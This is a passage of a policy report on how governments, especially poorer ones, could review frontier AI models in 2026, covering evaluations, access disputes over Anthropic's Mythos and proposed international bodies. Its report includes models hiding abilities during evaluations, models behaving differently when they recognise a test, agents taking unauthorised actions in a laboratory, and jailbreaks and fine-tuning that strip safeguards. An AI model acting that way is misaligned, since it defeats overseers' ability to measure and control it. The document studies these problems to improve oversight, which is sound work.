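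Britain's institute published a harder test that December. One team trained some models to hide their abilities during evaluations, and another tried to distinguish them from models that really were weak. Asking questions did not work, because the models hiding their abilities imitated weak ones well. Studying the models' internal activity was more promising but too unreliable to be enough on its own. Training a model a little further on a correct answer worked best, because it brought out the hidden ability. An outsider can do this with an open-weight model but usually needs the developer's help with a closed one.

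Developers often give outside testers much less than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Google gave its outside testers no more than customer-style access to Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not name them. OpenAI had the final say over which parts of testers' reports appeared in the document it published with a model. A ministry reading such a document might think it included everything the testers found.

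Testers also need time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. This is one person's recollection, and better tools may have made testing faster since.

In the agent test, the institutes let two models try each hacking task ten times. On one set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 tasks, and the other did so on 39. A tester who tried each task only once could therefore have wrongly concluded that a model could not do many of these tasks.

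The estimates of the models' success rates became more precise over the first five attempts but hardly improved after that. The institutes also found that doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. These findings apply to two models and two sets of tasks. A more capable agent might make much better use of more tokens, so testers would have to measure these effects again.

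### Why a model may behave differently in use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use by showing them records of AI conversations and tasks from both. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

Some but not all models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*, which summarises the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Anthropic found a direct sign of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test.

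The effect can also go the other way. In the agent test, one task asked for a fake identity and an application for a US Social Security number. The agent complied, but called the work a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had treated the application as real. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed to detect that its environment was simulated, and attributed many of them to unrealistic tools.

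Tests also differ from real use for more ordinary reasons. A nurse may mix two languages, attach a blurred photograph or return to the same conversation ten times in a shift. The company that builds the nurses' app may add its own instructions to the model, and the developer may update the model after the test. A ministry would learn more by testing the finished app in a few clinics than by testing the model alone, and it should keep checking the app after launch.

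### What the health ministry could use

| Output | What the ministry could take from it | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel's report | A reason to demand tests in the nurses' language | Results for the model on offer |
| International AI Safety Report | A guide to what current tests can miss | Results for the model on offer |
| Network's guidance for evaluators | A procedure for planning and recording a test | People to carry it out |
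| Multilingual test | Translated prompts and a method for grading replies | Medical questions, and results that name the model |
| Agent test | Examples of tasks, and evidence that AI graders need checking | A realistic copy of the clinic's software |

Singapore's institute published the prompts from the multilingual test with its free testing software, Moonshot, so a ministry in Tanzania could run the Kiswahili ones on the model it has been offered. The prompts test whether a model helps with crimes and other harmful requests, but not whether it gives the right dose of a malaria drug. Because the prompts are public, developers may have trained newer models on them.

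The ministry would therefore need its own medical questions, and more of them than the joint tests used. Suppose it asks 156, the number of tasks per language in the agent test, and gets no dangerous answers. The true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 19 per 1,000, because a model with that rate would give none in 156 questions about 5 per cent of the time (0.981¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per 1,000, the ministry would need to ask about 3,000 questions and get no dangerous answers.

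Grading three thousand answers is manageable. At two minutes per answer, it would take an experienced nurse 100 hours, or 200 hours in total if a second nurse checks everything. Someone would also have to write questions like those nurses ask, and repeat the exercise when the developer replaces the model. Several countries that share a language and similar treatment guidelines could split that work. They would learn how often the model makes mistakes that a nurse can recognise, but would still depend on someone with deeper access to the model to find hidden behaviour.

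## Who could examine the most advanced models in 2026

A ministry can put 3,000 questions to any model it can buy, but hardly anyone could buy Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to organisations it had picked. Over the following months, central banks, finance ministers and close allies of the United States tried to get access. Whether they got it depended on both Anthropic and the US government.

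| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Late April | A plan to add about 70 more stalls | The White House, which opposed it |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after talks with the US government |
| 12 June | Foreigners lose Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone | US Commerce Department |
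| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations may have Mythos 5 back | US Commerce Department |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | US Commerce Department, which lifted its controls the day before |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 goes to approved partners, but Britain's testers do not get it before release | Anthropic |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that the EU's cybersecurity agency is testing Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after talks with the Commission |
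| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 comes out, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it | Anthropic |

### Partners, testers and those who waited

Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write code to exploit them. One of the bugs it found had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Criminals could use such a model to break into banks and hospitals, so Anthropic first offered it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to organisations that could repair the software. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. About forty other organisations joined them. On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private online forum got past the restrictions and into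 the model.

The partners used Mythos to search their own code, which is different from examining the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined it by testing it on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), so a review of the April version would already have been out of date in May.

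Other governments had to ask for access to Mythos. The model dominated the April meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Washington (The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, 2026). On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that "all relevant institutions" should have access, so that a few big American companies did not gain an unfair advantage (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). India negotiated with Anthropic and the US government for early access (Kumar, *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*, 2026). Euro-area finance ministers discussed the model on 4 May, without result.

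Some regulators that asked for access to Mythos also saw a danger in it. Switzerland's financial regulator warned that immediate, broad access could threaten Swiss banks, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. A bank that learns of a thousand flaws in a week may not be able to fix them before someone else finds them.

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to 120. It said that more users meant more chances of misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them without slowing the model down for federal users such as the National Security Agency. Anthropic expanded the programme in June, after what it called close collaboration with the government and others.

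### Poorer countries and the Financial Stability Board

The new partners were in countries friendly to the United States. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 from the Financial Times: Canada, eight European countries, Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The list includes no low-income country and none in Africa or Latin America. It is incomplete, since Anthropic mentioned more than 15 countries.

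Anthropic's way of choosing partners helps explain this. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That is a sensible way to prevent the most harm with few users, but Rwanda has only about 14 million people, so even an attack on its whole payment system would affect far fewer than 100 million. Rwandans still benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows, but much less if the flaw is in software that only their own government uses.

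Press reports and official statements from these months do not mention any low-income state, or any body acting for such states, asking to examine Mythos. Some may have asked privately, and others may not have asked because they expected a refusal. Low-income states had reason to be interested. The IMF warned in May that emerging and developing countries "may be disproportionately exposed" to attackers who look for weak defences (Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026)).

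The closest thing to a shared channel was the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among 24 countries and jurisdictions. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported on 18 May that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, had asked Anthropic to brief members on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system. South Africa is a member, as TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) notes, so at least one African government was due to hear from the company directly. The board also has regional groups that reach about 70 other jurisdictions, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026).

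Those groups could pass a warning to a central bank in a poor country within days. But in a briefing, officials hear what the developer decides to tell them, and they cannot run their own tests. At the end of August the board was still considering what it could do within its mandate.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Fable 5, which anyone could use, came with separate AI systems that detected dangerous requests and passed them to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which only Glasswing partners could use, was the same model with some of these safeguards removed.

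Three days later the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. India had only just gained access to Mythos, according to *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026).

An administration official explained the decision to Axios in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had got round the safeguards. The government had already asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. It now wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports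 that the administration also feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia would use the models.

Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

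The security case does not depend on that one jailbreak. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that in a brief first test AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would disable the safeguards very broadly. Anthropic expected that somebody would probably find one eventually. Anyone who did could turn a public product into something close to Mythos 5. A government that took this risk seriously might reasonably want a few more weeks to repair its systems.

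Nationality was a poor basis for restricting access, though, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The order also shut out foreign defenders and testers. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter arguing that the order would slow efforts to fix software, and that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance on rivals, including Kimi 2.7, a freely available Chinese model. Export lawyers doubted that the department could use its powers this way, since customers use a model remotely and nobody ships it abroad.

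Britain asked for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Officials indicated they were more likely to relax the ban for everyone than for one country (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations for a time after that, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

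Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. A foreign regulator therefore could not judge whether the models had become safer or the government had simply changed its mind. OpenAI was affected too. After a request from the government, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, which makes it harder to attribute the whole episode to the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic.

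### Europe gets in, and Britain misses a version

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was close to getting Mythos when the order came. Anthropic had offered it access after a meeting with the European Commission on 29 May, but the EU first had to arrange a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version.

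The American order explains only part of that delay. It lasted 18 days, but Anthropic and the EU argued for months about what the access should include. OpenAI was much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Since 2 August the Commission had been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of the most advanced models, and it had said it would seek access if necessary. This may have led both companies to act sooner. But *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already given ENISA an earlier cybersecurity model, and nobody has said whether Anthropic would have shared Mythos without the law.

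ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and in September neither side would say which configuration the agency had. This matters because testing with the safeguards on mostly shows how well they work, while testing with them off shows what the model can do. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also promises the EU its own evaluation capacity, which should be working in 2027.

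By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company gave no public reason.

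British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist. Another possibility is that AISI had become less welcome because it reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI agents had taken unauthorised actions in its laboratory. The timing alone is weak evidence for that, and OpenAI, which faced the same criticism, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release only days later. The one missed version may turn out to be an exception, but AISI had no right to the model and could do nothing about the decision.

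### A discovery that other states cannot check

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

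The Record reported that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. This second opinion is worth more than one on a model's safety would be, because a competent mathematician who sees the full argument can check every step without trusting its author. But other governments have not seen the argument, so they have to trust Britain and the United States.

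The companies have good reason to keep the method secret, because publishing it would help attackers before anyone had time to switch algorithms. Without it, other states can still list which of their systems use the older algorithms, and their mathematicians can study the newer standards, which are public. They can also watch whether better-informed organisations take expensive precautions, which are more convincing than press releases. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027, and the National Security Agency has urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up theirs.

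A shared review body with a few cryptographers could go further by encrypting secret messages with weakened versions of several common algorithms and asking the companies to recover them. Correct answers would prove that the companies could break those versions, without revealing the method to the body. The body would have to keep the results confidential because they would show which algorithms were at risk. The test would also miss any weakness too slight to show up in a practical attack.

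Because the companies used unreleased models, a body that reviewed only released ones would have had no warning of any of this.

### Testing open models without permission

The order of 12 June worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so it could cut off every user at once. Nobody can cut off a reviewer's access to an open-weight model that the reviewer has already downloaded.

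The best open models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap had averaged about three months on a broad index of abilities. It may be wider for hacking. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, though not necessarily open ones. Together, these estimates suggest that a body could have used open models to study abilities like those of Mythos Preview, without asking anyone for access, at some point between July 2026 and June 2027, though this is uncertain. ENISA negotiated for access and got it in September 2026.

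Older and smaller models can already do some of the same work. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had first picked out the relevant code for them, and finding where to look is a large part of the job.

Large models cost money to run, even when they are free to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of only 30 countries with public cloud centres that offer the specialised chips needed. Smaller versions run on ordinary servers, but testing one reveals little about the full model. This is another reason to pool resources, since forty governments could share one set of machines.

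From the results, the forty governments would at least learn what attackers can already do. They should assume that attackers use models without safeguards. According to Gomes, AISI found that training on a few dozen examples can remove an open model's safeguards in minutes. Testing how often such a model refuses harmful requests therefore doesn't show what a determined criminal could get from it.

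If the nurses' app runs on an open model, the health ministry also benefits because reviewers can test the exact version the nurses will use, and that version will not change until the ministry changes it. But the findings would not carry over to Claude or GPT. The supply of open models also depends on developers, who cannot withdraw a model they have already released but can keep the next one closed.

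### What eight months can show about access by consent

The clearest evidence that a host state can veto access comes from 12 June. The company, the models and the users stayed the same that day, but by night nobody outside the United States could use either model. Britain's close alliance with the United States did not exempt it. It is much harder to say how often governments will use this veto, because the United States issued one formal order in these months and applied informal pressure at least twice, all under a single administration.

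It is also hard to tell why some reviewers got access and others did not. AISI had skills that Anthropic found useful, while the EU had a large market and a new law. Both also represent rich allies of the United States, so their cases cannot separate the effects of skill or market size from the effect of alliance. No group of poorer states is known to have asked for access, so there is no direct evidence of how a developer would respond or whether such a group would have the leverage that the formal models require. Much of the evidence also comes from anonymous officials and from statements by a company that was in dispute with its government.

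AISI had no legal right to examine Mythos Preview or Fable 5, but with developer consent it measured what Mythos Preview could do and found a weakness in Fable 5 before the public could use it. It could not promise anyone a review of the next version. A government that relied on AISI would have had results for Mythos Preview in April, but none for Mythos 5.1 on the day it came out.

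## Proposals for a shared AI review body, tested against the evidence

Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed bodies that might review frontier models more reliably than Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' consent. Most of these proposals address global catastrophe or competition between great powers, so it is not obvious how they would help a health ministry without its own experts.

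### Designs from researchers

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, outlined four bodies:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to report what scientists agree on. The UN's scientific panel now does much of this.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor whether they do.
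- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly, much as Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would give researchers the computing power and model access they need to study safety.

Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, but they are frank about their proposals' weaknesses. They expect standards to lag behind the technology and doubt that the safety project would get enough access to models.

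They also suggest that states could refuse AI from countries that the governance organisation has not certified. They compare this to closing airspace to flights from countries that fail international aviation standards. The UN aviation agency only audits each country's oversight, and large markets such as the United States and the EU decide which airlines to ban.

Robert Trager, a co-author, developed this idea with other colleagues in a separate 2023 paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their proposed organisation would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. Member states would then ban imports of goods made with AI from any jurisdiction without a certificate. A ministry with no experts could easily follow this rule by checking whether the developer's home country was certified. But a regulator's certificate is weak evidence that a particular product is safe. The American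 aviation regulator had one of the best reputations in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes.

*An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, also from 2023, proposes a body of developers and outside evaluators to fix three problems with AI testing: there are too few kinds of evaluator, they spread their effort badly, and they may compete by lowering their standards. Including developers should make it easier to get access to their models, but it also gives them influence over the people who test those models.

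In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes. It would start with joint evaluations, then develop safeguards, monitor compliance and eventually try out data centre inspections. Under the proposal, only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips.

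Belfield chose chips because so few companies can make them. Each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The plan assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if they did not.

| Design | Who reviews | What evidence they use | What power they have | What a state without expertise gets |
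|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Scientists | Published research | None | General warnings |
| Governance organisation | Its own staff, perhaps with industry | Governments' reports, possibly inspections | Standards, perhaps monitoring | Model rules and help applying them |
| Collaborative | Its own staff or partners | Whatever developers provide under contract | A large customer's bargaining power | A model, training and local adaptation |
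| Safety project | Researchers | Models that developers lend | None | Better testing methods |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Assessors who examine regulators | National laws and enforcement records | Import bans by member states | A list of approved countries |
| Consortium | Outside evaluators | Developers' models and records | Whatever developers agree to | Any results that the members publish |
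| International AI Agency | National institutes, later inspectors | Model tests and data centre audits | Access to chips | Assurance about the developer's regulator |

Of these designs, only the collaborative is meant to tell a ministry whether a particular model would work in its hospitals. Belfield's plan could help indirectly, because it would have national regulators test powerful models before release. If those regulators shared their complete reports, a ministry could use them as a starting point.

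### What governments proposed in 2026

In February, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, it calls for a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone could adapt. The commons would save a ministry from writing its own testing software, but someone would still have to run the tests.

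In September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, went further in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They asked governments to ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds.

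Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The first 22 signatories included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that nobody from the United States, China, Britain or France was among them. The call does not create an agency or specify any thresholds. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission supported it.

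The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws and hold developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. That would be faster, and states elsewhere would benefit if it made the models safer, but it would not help them judge a model for their own use.

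#### The Paris Call

On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the ten companies that joined them: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Sierra Leone had attended the meeting.

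ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Developers promise to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models, and to build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will develop a common evaluation framework, drawing on the network of AI safety institutes. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository, and improve their warnings about serious incidents.

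The repository could be very useful to a health ministry, especially if it names the models, which the network's multilingual test did not. However, the planned evaluations will concentrate on hacking, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, so a ministry could not use them to find out whether a model confuses two malaria drugs.

The declaration's promises are voluntary. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said he had nothing against the content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Emmanuel Macron of France has since said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the declaration by 23 November. He suggested enforcing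 it by requiring companies to accept its principles to gain access to markets. If Google and Meta still refused, governments would have to be willing to do without their models.

#### The UN Secretary-General's call

Macron was addressing a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, Guterres wants the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice.

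Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the framework as a structure within which countries could build their own safety systems, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. A state without expertise would therefore get help to become a reviewer, similar to the help the IAEA offers countries new to nuclear power. The framework would not be a treaty or a regulation.

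Guterres has also proposed a fund to build AI capacity, with about 3 billion dollars in initial pledges. One per cent of that would pay for three average-sized institutes for a year. But Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the summit's declaration names no donors, and the newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up both proposals.

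China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) mentions this proposal and argues for a system centred on the UN. A state that depends on both American and Chinese models may prefer a body that can examine both.

### A frontier model for a country's hospitals

Suppose the health ministry's nurses already use an AI model, and a company now offers one for the country's hospitals. It would summarise patients' records, translate discharge instructions, and warn staff about dangerous prescriptions. None of the proposed review bodies exists yet, but the ministry could borrow the method that INSAG, the IAEA's safety advisers, recommended for a country's first reactor, and start from a review by an experienced regulator.

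The ministry looks for a country whose regulator has examined the same product for use in hospitals. It asks for the complete report, including the test questions, the failures, the model's settings and a list of what the reviewers could not see. The report could contain trade secrets, so the developer may have to agree to its release, and the ministry should ask for it before signing anything. If the ministry finds only the developer's own tests and a government institute's report on hacking, it has no equivalent of the reference plant used in nuclear licensing and should plan a much smaller trial.

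**Check what differs locally.** Suppose a suitable review exists, and that the foreign hospitals work in English.

| What differs | What the ministry can reuse | What someone must check locally |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Results on general medical knowledge | Notes and instructions in the languages that staff and patients use |
| Use | The error rate for summarising records | Any task that the foreign hospitals do not give the model |
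| Medicines and patients | Warnings about common drug combinations | Local medicines, malaria, and patients without recent blood tests |
| Safeguards | Tests of the developer's own filters | Whether the local app keeps the filters on, and who sees the warnings |
| Model version | Most results, if the version and settings match | A sample of the tests after every change |

The ministry should not rely on the developer to list the differences between the local product and the original. European regulators missed the dangerous software in the 737 MAX partly because nobody had pointed it out as new. As a simple precaution, the ministry can put several hundred of the foreign reviewer's English questions to the local product. If it does much worse than the original, there is a difference the developer did not list.

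In an invented example of the local test, the foreign review found that the model missed 2 per cent of dangerous prescriptions. Local pharmacists write 1,000 dangerous prescriptions using their own medicines and abbreviations, and the model misses 38, or 3.8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2.6 to 5.0 per cent, so the model almost certainly does worse on local prescriptions than it did in the foreign review.

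The ministry could get outside help where its own expertise falls short. Pharmacists from a neighbouring country with similar medicines could check the questions and the grading. Finding out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test requires specialists with deeper access. A shared review body would be most valuable for this work, because local effort cannot replace that access. The ministry still needs a few people of its own, perhaps a senior pharmacist and someone who can read a technical evaluation, to decide what to ask and whether the answers make sense.

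**The decision should stay national.** The ministry has to compare the model's error rate of 3.8 per cent with what happens now. If overworked pharmacists miss 30 per cent of dangerous prescriptions, the model could still save many lives as an extra check.

False alarms matter too. Suppose the hospitals write 100,000 prescriptions a year, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The model catches 962 of them. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 99,000 safe ones, it raises 4,950 false alarms, so only about one warning in six is correct. Staff may soon start ignoring all the warnings. The minister might therefore approve the record summaries, try out the prescription warnings in two hospitals, and require pharmacists to keep doing their own checks.

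### Where an AI model is unlike a reactor

A reactor runs for decades, but Anthropic released three new versions of its Mythos model in the seven months after the first, an average of one every 72 days. If the hospitals' local checks took ten weeks, they would finish just as the next version arrived. The ministry could ask for a contract that keeps the tested version available for a year, but it would then miss a year of improvements, possibly including repairs to the safeguards. An open-weight model on the hospitals' own computers would avoid forced changes, but the ministry would have to maintain it.

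Nuclear reviewers also have detailed standards to compare a plant with. The AI institutes agree on much of how to measure a model, but not on how many dangerous prescriptions it should be allowed to miss. A foreign regulator's approval therefore reflects that country's idea of acceptable risk. The ministry has to set its own limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the model passes.

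A model the ministry never approved can also harm it. Criminals could use one to break into the hospitals' records, or a software supplier could add one to the records system in a routine update. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, thinks an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. Poor countries have little protection against such attacks. Gill cites World Bank figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A shared review body would therefore need to warn states about dangerous models, including those they don't plan to buy.

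#### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that software is easier to copy and harder to detect than a physical material like uranium. AI also changes faster than institutions do, and private companies lead its development. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, while Hiroshima left little doubt that the atomic bomb was dangerous. The IAEA itself has often struggled to enforce its rules.

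Some scholars reply that inspectors could monitor chips and data centres, which are physical and come from few suppliers. Others point out that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation, and that controlling them does little once someone has released a trained model's weights. Hatz replies that comparing even very different technologies can provide useful concepts, show what has failed before and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but not to copy the IAEA.

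The objection about detection matters less for the hospitals because it applies mainly to the IAEA's search for secret weapons programmes, and the ministry already knows about the model a company is trying to sell it. The nuclear services most relevant to the ministry are safety reviews and help for new regulators, which countries request voluntarily. The objections about speed and private control are much more serious, since a reviewer needs current evidence and the company has most of it.

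In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. According to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A review body could meet the same suspicion if it examined only what the American government allowed, using methods that American companies had chosen.

### How the designs hold up

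Formal models suggest that pooled review is likely to fail if reviewers share one source of evidence, if their governments cannot credibly refuse the product, if the host state can veto access, or if reviewers depend on the developer. Many proposals do not settle these points, so the judgments in this table are based on outlines rather than finished rules.

| Design | Main source of evidence | Can members credibly refuse a model? | Can the host state block it? | Main threat to independence |
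|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Published research, much of it from developers | They get no verdict to act on | Hardly | Governments that nominate members |
| Governance organisation or certification | The developer's home regulator | Only if large markets take part | Yes, by refusing an assessment | Pressure to certify powerful countries |
| Collaborative | Developers under contract | Yes, if it has other suppliers | Yes | Its own wish to distribute models |
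| Safety project | Models on loan | No | Yes | Fear of losing access |
| Consortium | Its developer members | No | Yes | Its developer members |
| International AI Agency | National testers and data centre audits | Through chips, if the producers agree | Yes | Governments that control chips |
| Paris Call | Developers and national institutes | Not without Macron's market condition | Yes | Developers' choice of evaluators |
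| Norwegian-Finnish institution and UN framework | Undecided | Undecided | Probably | Undecided |

A certifying body would find it hardest to refuse certification. If it refused to certify the United States, its members would have to give up most of the best models or ignore their own rule. Knowing this, the body would be under great pressure to find the American system adequate. The threat of refusal would work better against a smaller producer that buyers could easily replace.

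Belfield's agency has real leverage, but mostly over the wrong states for this purpose. American companies and their suppliers in allied countries dominate the market for advanced chips, so the United States could use chips to pressure other states, but they could not easily do the same to it. Chips also matter little to a ministry that rents a model over the internet. If the ministry wanted to run an open model itself, the rule might hurt it, because a state with no experts would have trouble building a certified regulatory system. An exemption for small chip orders would avoid this.

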